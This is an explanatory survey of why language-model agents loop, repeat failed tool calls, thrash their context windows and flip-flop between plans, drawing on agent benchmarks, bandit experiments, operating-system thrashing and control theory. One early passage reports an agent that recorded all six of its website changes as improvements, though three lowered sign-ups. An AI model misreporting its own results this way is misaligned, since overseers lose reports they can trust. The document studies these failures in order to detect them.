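Several of these definitions include a condition such as "without progress". *ProcCtrlBench*, for example, defines a duplicate step as a highly similar call made "despite the absence of substantive state change", so someone has to decide which changes are substantive.

The simplest way to detect a loop is to check whether anything has changed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests raising an alarm when the state has stayed the same for $k$ steps. With $k = 3$ and the file version as the state, the alarm in the example goes off at step 10, during the polling. Like any check for an unchanged state, it misses the oscillation.

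A better measure for this task is the number of failing tests. A rule that allowed three edits without an improvement would fire at step 8 and ignore the polling. But it would also flag an agent halfway through a large restructuring, where no test can pass until the last piece is in place. *Stop Going in Circles* uses a more detailed measure in its household tasks, where the program clears its counts whenever the agent finds a new object, completes a required operation such as cooling something, or puts a required item in its place for the first time. This works because the designers know in advance what these tasks involve.

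The agent's own opinion of its progress is a poor substitute for measured results. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) describes an agent that was trying to increase sign-ups on a website. Its first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The next three followed standard marketing advice, such as adding a customer testimonial, but lowered sign-ups to 91. The agent judged its own changes and recorded all six as improvements. When the evaluator used the real sign-up figures instead, it rejected the harmful changes.

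No rule based on repetition would have flagged that run, because the agent made six different changes. The conversion count showed the problem at once, but many tasks have no such number. For instance, an agent writing a long report can revise the same paragraph for hours, and it takes judgement to decide whether the tenth version is better than the ninth.

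## Why do language models repeat actions that did not work?

Language models sometimes repeat a failed action because the history of it has been lost, but they also repeat actions whose poor results are still in the prompt. A missing stopping condition in the program can explain why a loop goes on for hours, but not why the model chose the failed action a second time. Researchers have looked for the reason in the model's tendency to copy, its failure to notice what it is doing, faults left by training, and a lack of variety in its choices.

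### Copying from the history

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied repeated choices with a standard problem called a multi-armed bandit. In one version, the model chooses among ten coloured buttons, each of which gives a random reward around its own average. At each of 50 steps, the model sees a list of its earlier presses and rewards, then presses one button. Its goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so it has to try enough buttons to find the good ones.

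The experiments used three of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Coverage measures how much a model has explored by step $t$:

$$C_t = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A} : N_t(a) > 0\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of buttons and $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the model has pressed button $a$. On average, the smallest model covered 40% of the ten buttons and the two larger ones covered 65%. Coverage hardly grew after the first ten steps. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, all three covered about 25%.

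A model could get stuck on a few buttons because they have given the highest rewards so far, or because they appear most often in its history. To separate these explanations, Schmied and colleagues wrote the histories themselves. They began with two to ten random presses, repeated the last press up to 100 times, and checked which button the model preferred next. The 2-billion-parameter model preferred the most frequent button in 96% of cases, even though the history contained a better one. The 27-billion-parameter model did so in only 14% of cases, and usually chose the button with the highest reward in the history. Since the experimenters controlled the number of repeats, this is good evidence that repetition in the history causes more repetition in the small model.

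Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, which strengthened the reasoning that led to higher rewards as the model played the game. Coverage rose by 12%. For histories with up to ten repeats, the model's share of choices for the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high for histories with many repeats. They suspect that the bias comes from earlier training, in which a model learns to imitate text. The improvement fits that idea but doesn't prove it, because rewards could reduce the bias whatever its origin.

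A failed action differs somewhat from a low reward, and *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested failed tool calls directly, in a simulated office with twelve tools. Each test stops an agent just before a call that will fail, for instance because a date is in the wrong format. Gumaan measured how likely the model was to write that exact call before the attempt, and again after the program added the call and its error message to the prompt.

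All six models, which had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, became more likely to write a call once their context showed that it had failed. On average, the failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 6% to 54%.

A neutral version of the history shows why. In it, the program acknowledges the call without reporting success or failure. If $a$ is the failed call and $C$ is the prompt before it, the total change splits into two parts:

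$$\log\frac{P(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{P(a \mid C)} = \underbrace{\log\frac{P(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}{P(a \mid C)}}_{\text{copying}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{P(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{P(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}}_{\text{effect of the error message}}$$

Copying accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message raised the probability of a repeat slightly further instead of lowering it, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again. In a second test, on repairing short Python programs, error messages slightly discouraged repeating the failed code, but copying had a much stronger effect.

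A failed call can become more probable without the model repeating it. When the models always chose their most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. The smallest model did so in 43% of cases, while two others, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, never did.

One limitation is that Gumaan wrote the failing calls, and the zero before the failure shows that none of the models would have made those mistakes by itself. When an agent makes its own mistake, the bad call was already likely, so copying may raise its probability less. Larger models copied less within each family, but Gumaan tested nothing above 1.7 billion parameters. A line fitted through the six results reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model can move that point to anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it.

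Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found signs of copying in somewhat larger models. They looked at attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When a model wrote a token, it gave unusual weight to tokens at about the same position in its earlier replies. This shows only that the model draws on those replies, so they also tested the effect of deleting most of the history. Qwen3-8B scored 39 in a maze with the full history, and 83 when the program regularly deleted everything except the latest round. Its average across eight tasks rose from 54.4 to 68.9. GPT-4o-mini's average rose less, from 64.6 to 71.1, and it did worse on some tasks.

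Deleting history also shortens the prompt and removes old mistakes, so these gains may not all come from reduced copying. However, Chen and colleagues found more loops on CodeGym when the program summarised the history.

### Failing to notice the repetition

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when already in a loop. They ran agents based on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B on web tasks, used a script to find repeated actions, and checked by hand that the website was not at fault. They saved the agent's full prompt at the third repetition and, for more extreme cases, at the sixth. Each model under test received a saved prompt and had to choose the next action.

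In one example, an agent is looking for an order from 19 April 2023. It has clicked a button that doesn't exist three times, with changing explanations: the order must be on page 2, then on page 1, then on page 2 again. Zhang and colleagues sort the possible responses into three types:

- The model clicks the same button again and shows no awareness of the repetition. They call this a hallucinated response.
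- The model tries something else but doesn't mention the repetition. They call this incomplete, because the change may be a coincidence.
- The model writes that it has clicked the same link repeatedly without effect, and tries another one. This is the ideal response.

The table gives the share of responses of the first type.

| Model | Repeated the action again |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% |
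| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 41.7% (incomplete test) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 21.3% (incomplete test) |

Small differences in the table mean little because an LLM judge, o4-mini, sorted the responses. It agreed with human graders 75.6% of the time in a check on 160 responses from all parts of the benchmark. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier.

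The test measures how often models continue a loop, but it doesn't show that they continue because they failed to detect it. A model may detect the repetition without writing about it. Every saved prompt also contains several copies of the bad action, so models could be continuing the loop by copying them. Separating these explanations would require comparing the saved prompts with versions that hold the same information but fewer copies.

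Two other results suggest that noticing a repeated call isn't enough to make an agent change its approach. The program in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* alerted agents when they repeated a call. The repetition stopped after 80 of 164 alerts, and only 20 of those 80 led to a substantive change in what the agent did.

Schmied and colleagues found a similar gap between what a model works out and what it does. They asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to work out the best button with a standard formula that adds a bonus for buttons it has rarely tried. The model's calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

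### Causes inside the model

Two studies look at what happens inside models when they repeat text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* examined Google's Gemma 4 models, which often break down when writing long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for the rest.

The researchers searched for neurons whose activity made the repeated text more likely and edited the model's weights. Reversing the effect of one neuron in the smallest model reduced loops from 13 in 128 responses to zero. However, they had used those same prompts to choose the neuron. On 96 new responses, loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit prevented five loops and introduced three others.

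Larger edits worked better on new responses, reducing loops from 46 in 384 to 12 across all four Gemma 4 models. The chosen edits clearly outperformed random edits of the same size in the second-smallest model, and under some settings in two of the others. These edits affect looping, but they don't identify a single "loop neuron", because the neurons that looked important changed from one looping response to the next.

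In the two larger models, long responses often ended in a different failure, in which the model kept correcting itself about a fact it couldn't recall, such as the title of a television episode. Weakening the repetition doesn't give the model that fact.

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested openly available models from the DeepSeek-R1, OpenThinker3, QwQ and Phi-4 families on competition mathematics. These models write out long reasoning before they answer. A response counted as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperature, a setting at which a model nearly always picks its most likely next token. At temperature zero, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose output it was trained on, looped in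 4%. Most models looped more on harder problems.

This pattern suggests that models loop where they have learned the next step badly, but the models also differ in many other ways. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained a small model from scratch on an artificial task. The model had to walk from a start point to a hub, choose one of five paths, and follow it to a goal. In the training examples, each step went forward with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3.

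The only hard decision is at the hub. A model that can't tell the five paths apart spreads the forward probability evenly, giving each path 0.7/5 = 0.14. Jumping back still has a probability of 0.3, so it becomes the most likely single move, even though the training examples usually went forward. A model that always picks the most likely move then goes from the start to the hub and back again indefinitely. More generally, if the easy move has probability $p$ and the model confuses $n$ hard moves, it gets stuck whenever

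$$p > \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The trained model behaved much like this. At temperature zero it reached the goal in 5.5% of tests, while guessing a path once would have succeeded in 20%. Shortening the paths, which made the right choice easier to learn, almost eliminated the loops.

The researchers found a second mechanism in a version where the training walks chose a path at random and returned to the start after each wrong one. The model learned almost equal probabilities for the five paths, but its small errors tended to favour the same path on every visit. At temperature zero, it succeeded in 44% of tests, and a typical run went down one path about 12 times. With some randomness, success rose to about 99%. Training on walks that slightly favoured untried paths removed the repeats. They retrained these small models after finding a software error in an earlier version of the paper, and the main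 conclusions held.

Both studies concern text that repeats within one response, so their findings apply only partly to agents. An agent writes its tool calls as text, so the same weaknesses could affect them. But in a text loop the model continues directly from its own repeated text, while an agent receives an observation between calls. The neuron edits are the least relevant to agents because they target specific failures in long lists. The hub task is more relevant because each move is a choice of action. If its results extend to agents, a coding agent with no clear idea for a fix would reread a file, because rereading is always an easy next step. That is plausible, but Pipis and colleagues didn't test agents with tools.

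### Too little variation

A model that responds to the same situation in the same way each time will repeat its mistakes even if it has no tendency to copy its earlier actions. Gumaan found that deleting a failed call from the history and letting the agent try again made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, even though the deletion should prevent copying. Deleting the call restored the prompt that had led to the mistake, and a model with no randomness gives the same response to the same prompt.

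Zenkri and Brock noticed by chance that variation helps when they tested OpenAI's o1 on the lockbox, the puzzle with four movable joints. The model chose a joint, and a robot arm moved it. The model received camera images, images with depth information, or an exact written description of the joints. It solved the box in 80% of trials with each kind of input, but it needed 15 steps to reach that rate with the exact description and only 11 with ordinary images. It also misread the images much more often than the description, so Zenkri and Brock suspected that the mistakes were helping.

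They tested this in a simulation with GPT-4o. After each action, the program reported the opposite of the true outcome with a set probability, from 0% to 60% in steps of 10 percentage points. The box itself behaved normally. They ran 30 trials at each probability, 210 in total.

The agent succeeded in 23.3% of trials when the reports were accurate. Success peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, then fell as the share of false reports rose further. Action loops followed the opposite pattern, appearing in about 80% of trials with accurate reports and about 26% less often when 40% of the reports were false.

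Zenkri and Brock set the noise level themselves, so the experiment supports the claim that noise changed both results in this puzzle. It doesn't show that the agent succeeded more often because it looped less, since the evidence for that link is a correlation of −0.69 between loops and success. Noise may have helped in another way, for example by leading the agent to try joints it would otherwise have ruled out. Success could also reduce looping, because a successful trial ends early and leaves fewer steps in which a sequence can repeat. Both models are old OpenAI models, and Zenkri and Brock leave open whether newer ones behave the same way.

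Better ways to add variety than false reports also appear to work. When Schmied and colleagues made their agents try every button once before choosing freely, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to the best known strategy. It could use the information well but didn't collect enough of it on its own.

### Newer models

Few of these experiments used models from 2026, but newer models still repeat failed calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on two sets of questions that agents answer with search tools. When the model planned one step at a time, it repeated an identical call at least once in 30–45% of tasks, often right after a call had failed or returned nothing. When it planned the whole task at once, the rate fell to 1.9% on one set and 5.9% on the other.

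The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how it planned. This doesn't settle which weakness is responsible, because an agent with a full plan has fewer chances to respond to a failure. Poorer tools made things worse, and the step-by-step rate on one set rose to 66.9% when the search tool returned only its top result.

Stronger models may repeat themselves less. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test with scientific tools, reports that weaker models often made repetitive calls. Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 16.55 calls per task and answered 23.4% correctly, while GPT-5 averaged 3.41 calls and answered 41.3% correctly. These averages include useful calls as well as repetitive ones.

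### Intervention and correlation

Changing a suspected cause and measuring the effect on repetition gives stronger evidence than only observing that the two occur together. The table sorts the explanations by the type of evidence behind them.

| Explanation | Evidence from intervention | Evidence only from correlation or observation |
|---|---|---|
| Copying from the history | Adding repeats to the history (Schmied and colleagues) or recording a failed call (Gumaan) made small models favour that action | Attention to earlier replies in models of around 8 billion parameters (Wan and colleagues) |
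| Failure to notice | None that isolates it | Models continue loops in saved prompts (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Badly learned next steps | Making the choice easier removed loops in a small model trained for the purpose (Pipis and colleagues) | Smaller reasoning models loop more, and harder problems cause more loops |
| Particular neurons | Editing them reduced repeated text in some Gemma 4 models (*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*) | None for repeated actions |
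| Too little variation | Noise reduced loops and raised success in GPT-4o (Zenkri and Brock) | Fewer loops as the reason for the higher success |

Copying is the best-supported explanation for repeated actions, but the experiments that isolate it used models far smaller than those in most working agents. Large current models also repeat failed calls, and the setup around them affects how often, but the evidence doesn't yet separate copying from other explanations.

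## Can an agent's context thrash the way computer memory does?

An agent can also repeat a call because its context no longer holds the result. Operating systems had a similar problem in the 1960s, when they kept moving data out of memory while programs still needed it. Engineers called this thrashing and learned to detect and prevent it. Some of their methods apply to agents, but an agent's context differs from computer memory in ways that affect what a detector can measure.

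### Pages, faults and working sets

Main memory is fast but small, so an operating system keeps most data on slower storage and copies it into memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. If a program tries to use a page that isn't in memory, a page fault occurs. The program waits while the system fetches the page, and if memory is full, the system has to remove another page to make room.

Programs tend to use only some of their pages at a time. *The Working Set Model for Program Behavior* (Denning, 1967) defines a program's working set $W(t, \tau)$ as the pages it has used in the last $\tau$ seconds of its own running time. If $\tau$ is too small, the system removes pages the program still needs, and if it is too large, memory fills up with pages the program has finished with.

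Several programs usually share one memory. When their working sets no longer all fit in it, fetching a page for one program pushes out a page that another program needs. The second program then faults too and pushes out another useful page, a process Denning called a "self-intensifying crisis".

Denning (1968), in *Thrashing*, explained why performance collapses instead of declining gradually. Let $m$ be the probability that a request causes a fault, and let $T$ be the time it takes to fetch a page, measured in units of the time between two requests. The share of its time that a program spends computing is then

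$$e(m) = \frac{1}{1 + mT}$$

For the fastest rotating storage of the day, $T$ was about 10,000. Suppose that ten identical programs exactly fill the memory and that one request in 10,000 causes a fault. Then $mT = 1$, and each program computes half of the time. If the system admits an eleventh program of the same size and divides the memory equally among all eleven, each program is missing one eleventh of its pages. $m$ then rises by about 0.09, and each program computes only about 0.1% of the time. Together, the eleven programs do roughly 1/400 of the work that the ten did.

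### One program with too little memory

A single program can also thrash. Suppose a program requests pages A, B, C and D in order, three times over. When memory is full, the system removes the page that has gone unused for longest, a rule called least-recently-used replacement. The table compares a memory that holds three pages (three "frames") with one that holds four.

| Request | Page | With three frames | With four frames |
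|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Fault | Fault |
| 2 | B | Fault | Fault |
| 3 | C | Fault | Fault |
| 4 | D | Fault, removes A | Fault |
| 5 | A | Fault, removes B | In memory |
| 6 | B | Fault, removes C | In memory |
| 7 | C | Fault, removes D | In memory |
| 8 | D | Fault, removes A | In memory |
| 9 | A | Fault, removes B | In memory |
| 10 | B | Fault, removes C | In memory |
| 11 | C | Fault, removes D | In memory |
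| 12 | D | Fault, removes A | In memory |

With three frames, the system always removes the page that the program is about to request, so all 12 requests fault. With four frames, only the first 4 requests fault. *Swapping Policies*, a lecture by Won, uses the same pattern with 50 pages and 10,000 requests. All 10,000 requests would fault with 49 frames, but only 50 would if there were one more frame.

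The faults are partly due to the replacement rule. A system that knew the future requests could handle all 12 with six faults, even with only three frames. Denning mentions an early attempt to predict requests on the Atlas computer, whose designers proposed a rule that detected looping requests and kept the pages the program would need soonest. The rule worked only for programs that looped, and it was costly to implement.

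### Detecting and curing thrashing

The usual warning sign of thrashing is a high number of page faults relative to useful work. Stanford lecture notes on operating systems define this ratio as page faults divided by instructions executed. If it rises above a threshold, the program needs more memory. If there is none to spare, the system moves a whole program out of memory.

Faults also rise when a healthy program starts on something new and needs different pages. To distinguish this from thrashing, Linux leaves a small record called a shadow entry whenever it removes a page from memory. If a program later requests that page, the entry shows that it was in memory before. According to a source-code comment in Android's copy of Linux, if such a page had been in active use until recently, the program's existing working set is thrashing.

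It is easy to miscount the pages that return to memory. According to a bug report and fix, one version of the Linux kernel counted a returning page only if the system had removed it recently. The count was therefore too low, which affected the Android program that uses it to detect thrashing.

Denning's main remedy was to reduce the load by running a program only when memory has room for its whole working set and making the others wait. Faster storage also helps, because it reduces $T$.

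### Paging an agent's context

*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) applies these ideas to the context window. Mason's program, Pichay, sits between Claude Code and the model and removes from each prompt any tool result that is larger than 500 bytes and more than four user turns old. In place of a file, it leaves a short note with the file's name and size and a suggestion to read it again if needed.

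In this comparison, the context window acts as main memory and the disk as slower storage. Pichay records a fault when the agent repeats a tool call with the same arguments after Pichay has removed the earlier result. Mason reports three very different fault rates.

| Setting | Faults | Divided by | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of 29 recorded sessions | 354 | 1,393,000 simulated removals | 0.0254% |
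| Ordinary coding session | 1 | 4 removed file reads | 25% |
| Session of 681 turns | 659 | 680 removals of all kinds | 97% |

The low rate in the replay is weak evidence that removal is safe. Pichay only simulated the removals, so the old results were still in the model's context and it had little need to request them again. The number of removals is also suspiciously high. Mason's full set of 857 sessions contained fewer than 20,000 file reads and shell commands, so the replay almost certainly counted the same results many times.

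In the ordinary session, Pichay's removals raised the free share of the context window from 7% to 43%. The one fault occurred because Pichay removed a plan based on its age, though the agent needed it throughout the session. The 25% fault rate therefore represents only one extra read.

The 97% is also hard to interpret. Only 606 of the 680 removals were file reads, fewer than the 659 faults. The session used several subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts for parts of a task), and Mason notes that they shared one record of removals with the main agent. A subagent's first read of a file could therefore count as a fault if Pichay had already removed the main agent's copy.

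Even so, the long session thrashed. From about turn 163, the agent kept rereading the same three files as Pichay kept removing them from its context. While planning, it cycled through seven files in three code repositories. The session eventually hit the provider's limit on requests, not the limit of the context window.

The three files totaled only 6,600 bytes, or about 1,600 tokens, so there was almost certainly room to keep them. Removing files by age caused the problem. Pichay also has a rule that keeps a file after its first fault until the agent edits it, which should stop such a cycle after one round if the files don't change.

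Some rereading can be worthwhile. A computer does no extra work to leave a page in ordinary memory, but an agent's provider charges for the whole prompt at every call. In Mason's example, keeping a 5,000-token file in the context for 20 turns adds 100,000 tokens of input, while rereading it once adds 5,000. Mason acknowledges that a reread also needs an extra model call. The average call in the data processed about 82,000 tokens, which would use up most of the saving.

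Removing old material from the context often does little harm. Mason had a model continue each of 18 sessions twice, once with the full context and once with most of the old tool results removed, which cut the context by about half. LLM judges preferred the shortened version in 37% of their verdicts and the full version in 28%, and called the rest ties. All of Mason's session data comes from one heavy user of one agent, so other people's fault rates could be very different.

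### What happens when a summary replaces the history

Pichay leaves a note for each missing file. Most agents instead summarise their older history. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects loops on CodeGym, prompting the model to preserve exact values, results and completed actions when summarising.

Summarising the history whenever it exceeded 4,096 tokens raised the share of Qwen3-8B runs with a loop from 29.0% to 57.3%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the share rose to 64.7%. These limits are tiny by current standards. They force compression within tasks of only about 12 to 15 steps, while a working agent may run for hundreds of steps before its context fills up.

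Most other models also looped more under compression, though by varying amounts. The Gemini rows include only tasks long enough to trigger compression, because long runs loop more often even with the full history.

| Model | Runs with a loop, full history | Runs with a loop, summarised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 43.7% |
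| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 46.5% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 47.1% |

Llama-3.1-8B is the exception. It looped in 44% of runs even with its full history, so perhaps it made little use of that history.

Compression changes many things at once, so Chen and colleagues also tested the loss of a single record. They took 300 points in compressed Qwen3-8B runs where the model was about to choose its next action, and prompted it with and without the latest tool call and its result. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record and in 48.8% without it. This is strong evidence that losing the record of a call causes this model to repeat it.

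The form of the record mattered much less than whether there was one. At 150 points where the model had originally looped, it repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with no record. In a related test, a note saying that the model had proposed the call but not run it had no effect.

The model was also somewhat selective in how it used the record. Chen and colleagues looked at 80 points where retrying an earlier call was reasonable because it had since returned something different. At these points, keeping the record reduced repeats only from 64.8% to 51.7%.

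These results seem to conflict with Gumaan's finding that having a failed call in the prompt makes a model more likely to repeat it. Gumaan's models were smaller than Qwen3-8B, and many of the calls recorded here had returned a usable answer instead of an error. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. A record of past actions can therefore discourage or encourage repetition, depending on the model and on what those actions returned.

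### Is this thrashing?

Under the definition used here, an agent is thrashing only if it spends most of its effort recovering what it has lost. In Chen and colleagues' runs, exact repeats made up 24.8% of Qwen3-8B's actions with a compressed history, compared with 6.6% with the full history. With compression, the share grew as runs went on and reached 42.8% between steps 15 and 19. Even that is less than half, and some of the repeats had nothing to do with lost information, so the average run wasn't thrashing, though individual runs may have been.

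Performance didn't collapse either, though compression reduced the share of solved tasks from 31.7% to 25.1% and raised the average number of steps from 12.2 to 15.0. Denning's formula may explain why the damage was limited. Fetching a page took as long as 10,000 ordinary requests, but an agent can fetch a lost result with about one extra call, so $T$ is close to 1. Even if an agent had to recover something once for every useful step, half its steps would still be useful.

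The number of faults can still jump suddenly, as the example with pages A to D shows. But the agent wastes most of its effort only if it refetches things constantly, as in Mason's long session.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A computer can move a page of memory to storage and load it back unchanged. An agent can reread a file that a summary of its context left out, but the summary may also omit a conclusion the agent drew from that file, such as why it rejected a fix. Unless the agent recorded that conclusion elsewhere, it has to work it out again and may reach a different answer.

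A summary can also make two different histories look the same. For example, a summary of the server-counting task might mention that the agent found a server but not whether it marked the server as visited. The model then can't tell whether marking it would be a new action or a repeat. Chen and colleagues prove a simple limit for this situation. If every action after compression has at least a probability $\delta$ of being a repeat, and an agent makes at most $\varepsilon$ repeats per task on average, then the average number of actions it takes after compression satisfies

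$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.2$ and at most one repeat per task, the agent can take only five such actions on average, since an agent that can't tell what it has already done can avoid loops only by taking fewer actions.

Another difference is that an operating system detects every page fault, because the program can't continue without the page. A language model can carry on without the missing information, by guessing or by overlooking it. In Mason's test of 18 sessions, two of the shortened versions produced empty replies because the user's next message depended on a removed result, and no tool call revealed the problem.

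Notes about missing material can help. When a new copy of the model took over a session that contained Pichay's notes, it wrote that it would reread the files it needed before starting work. An ordinary summary may not indicate that anything is missing.

Lost information also does not explain many of the loops. In 25.2% of Chen and colleagues' compressed runs, the agent repeated a call it could still see, which is close to the 29.0% of runs that looped with the full history. In another 32.1% of compressed runs, the agent repeated only calls that the program had summarised. Memory loss therefore seems to account for most of the increase in looping, but not for the loops that occur without compression.

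Adding an explicit list of past actions to the summary didn't stop the looping. 52.0% of runs looped when the list was a trace of every executed call, and 62.7% looped when it was a ledger of attempted actions. This is surprising, since a one-line record worked well in the test of single decisions. One reason may be that small risks add up over a run. If a model had a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 12 steps, and the steps were independent, about a third of its runs would contain a repeat.

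Denning's remedy also needs adjustment, because an operating system can make one program wait while another runs, but an agent's context usually serves a single task. The nearest equivalent is to divide the task so that each part fits into its own context. Claude Code does this with subagents, which accounted for 567 of Mason's 857 sessions. Dividing the task doesn't help much if each part still needs the same large set of files.

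### Thrashing on the servers that run the models

Thrashing in Denning's original sense occurs in the computers that serve agents. A server keeps its calculations for an agent's prompt in the memory of its graphics processor (GPU) so that it doesn't have to process the whole prompt again at every call. Many agents share this memory, and each agent's portion grows until its task ends.

*KAIROS* (Yuan, Chowdhury and Talati, 2026) examines the effect of slowing a GPU to save power, using one GPU that served an average of 17 coding agents at a time. Reducing its speed from 1,680 to 900 megahertz cut power use by about 30% and hardly affected performance. Below 900 megahertz, performance fell sharply and energy use rose. Agents took longer to finish while new ones kept arriving, so their combined contexts outgrew the available memory. The server then had to discard stored calculations and redo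 them, which slowed the agents further.

KAIROS, Yuan and colleagues' system, uses Denning's remedy. It makes new agents wait if their contexts would take the total above 95% of capacity, and resumes admitting them when the total falls below 90%. Together with adjustments to the GPU's speed, this reduced power use by 27% on average while meeting the target for agents' speed.

This kind of thrashing slows an agent but doesn't remove anything from its prompt. Once the server has redone the calculations, the model receives the same text as before, with nothing new in it to cause repetition. In their main tests, Yuan and colleagues replayed recorded requests, so the agents' decisions couldn't change. In a live system, delays might affect decisions indirectly, for example if a tool call or login expired during the wait.

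A monitor that reads trajectories won't detect the problem, because the actions look normal and only take longer. The operator has to measure how often the server discards results from memory that it later has to recompute.

### A fault rate for agents

A detector for thrashing in an agent's context could copy the idea of shadow entries. Whenever the program removed or summarised a tool result, it would keep a small record outside the prompt, containing the call, a hash of the result and the time of removal. When the agent made the same call again, the program could sort it into one of four cases.

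| Earlier result | Same result comes back | Different result comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the context word for word | Possible loop, but not a memory fault | Useful check |
| Removed or summarised | Context fault | New information that the agent would have needed anyway |

The fault rate would be the number of context faults divided by the number of tool calls over a recent stretch of the run:

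$$F_t = \frac{\text{context faults in the last } w \text{ calls}}{w}$$

If 11 of the last 20 calls were context faults, the fault rate would be 55% and the agent would be thrashing. Counting tokens instead of calls would give more weight to large files and measure the overhead more accurately.

Mason's fault rate divides faults by removals, which measures how well the program chooses what to remove. Dividing by calls instead measures how much of the agent's effort goes into recovering lost material. Mason's ordinary session, with its single reread, would have a very low rate by this second measure. In *Delivery, Not Storage*, only 24 of the 61 rereads could count as context faults, because only those were of content from before a compression.

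The records could also help choose a remedy. If the program removes the oldest material first, it can count the tokens it has removed since it dropped a given file. If the agent reloads that file after another 3,000 tokens of removals, a context with about 3,000 tokens more room would have kept it. If a little more room would have prevented most faults, a slightly larger limit may be enough. If most faults involve one or two files, the program can keep those files in context.

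The rate would still be too low in some cases. An agent may open a file with a reading tool and later print it with a shell command, which wouldn't match the original call. It may also redo reasoning it has lost without repeating a call. The rate also can't include cases where the agent needed something it had lost and carried on without it.

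## How can flip-flopping between plans be recognised?

An agent can have all the information it needs in its context and still make no progress because it keeps switching between the same plans, often with a sensible reason for each switch. This is a form of oscillation, which control engineers studied long before anyone studied language-model agents.

### How feedback causes oscillation

A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target (the set point), and turns the heater on or off. Suppose the set point is 20°C. The room warms by 0.2° a minute when the heater is hot and cools by 0.1° a minute when it is cold. The heater takes five minutes to respond to each command. If the thermostat switches the heater at exactly 20°, the room reaches 21° before it starts to cool, then falls to 19.5° before it starts to warm. This cycle repeats every 22.5 minutes.

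Engineers call this a limit cycle, a repeating pattern that a system settles into from different starting points. A room ends up in the same cycle whether it starts at 15° or 25°. The thermometer is accurate throughout, and the delay alone causes the oscillation.

The size of the reaction matters too. Suppose a different controller changes the temperature at each step by $g$ times the error it has measured, where $g$ is called the gain. With an up-to-date measurement, a gain of 1 removes the error in one step. If the measurement is one step old, the error $e_t$ follows

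$$e_{t+1} = e_t - g\,e_{t-1}$$

If a room starts one degree off and the gain is 1, the errors run 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1 and keep repeating. With a gain of 0.25, they shrink smoothly, running 1, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.31. An agent that manages a website could overcorrect as in the high-gain case if it added servers, saw no improvement yet, added more, and later removed too many.

Noise causes a different kind of switching. If the thermometer's reading flickers around 20°, a thermostat that switches at exactly 20° will turn the heater on and off repeatedly. *Types of Feedback Control*, a University of Exeter teaching page, describes the usual remedy, hysteresis, in which the thermostat uses a slightly lower temperature for turning the heater on than for turning it off.

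Hysteresis doesn't remove the limit cycle. If the thermostat in the example turns the heater on at 19.5° and off at 20.5°, the room swings between 19° and 21.5°, and each cycle takes 37.5 minutes. The swings are wider and slower than before, because the delay is still there. A similar rule for plans can stop an agent from reacting to noise, but it can't correct for information that arrives late.

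### Detecting oscillation in a signal

A standard method from process control looks at how far a signal strays from its set point, and for how long. Hägglund (1992), in *Disturbance Supervision in Feedback Loops*, adds up the size of the error $e(t)$ between one crossing of the set point and the next:

$$\text{IAE} = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} |e(t)|\,dt$$

Under good control, the error is small and crosses zero often, so the integrated absolute error (IAE) stays low. A disturbance causes a larger and longer deviation. If the IAE exceeds a limit, the program counts one disturbance, and if it counts too many within a set period, it reports an oscillation.

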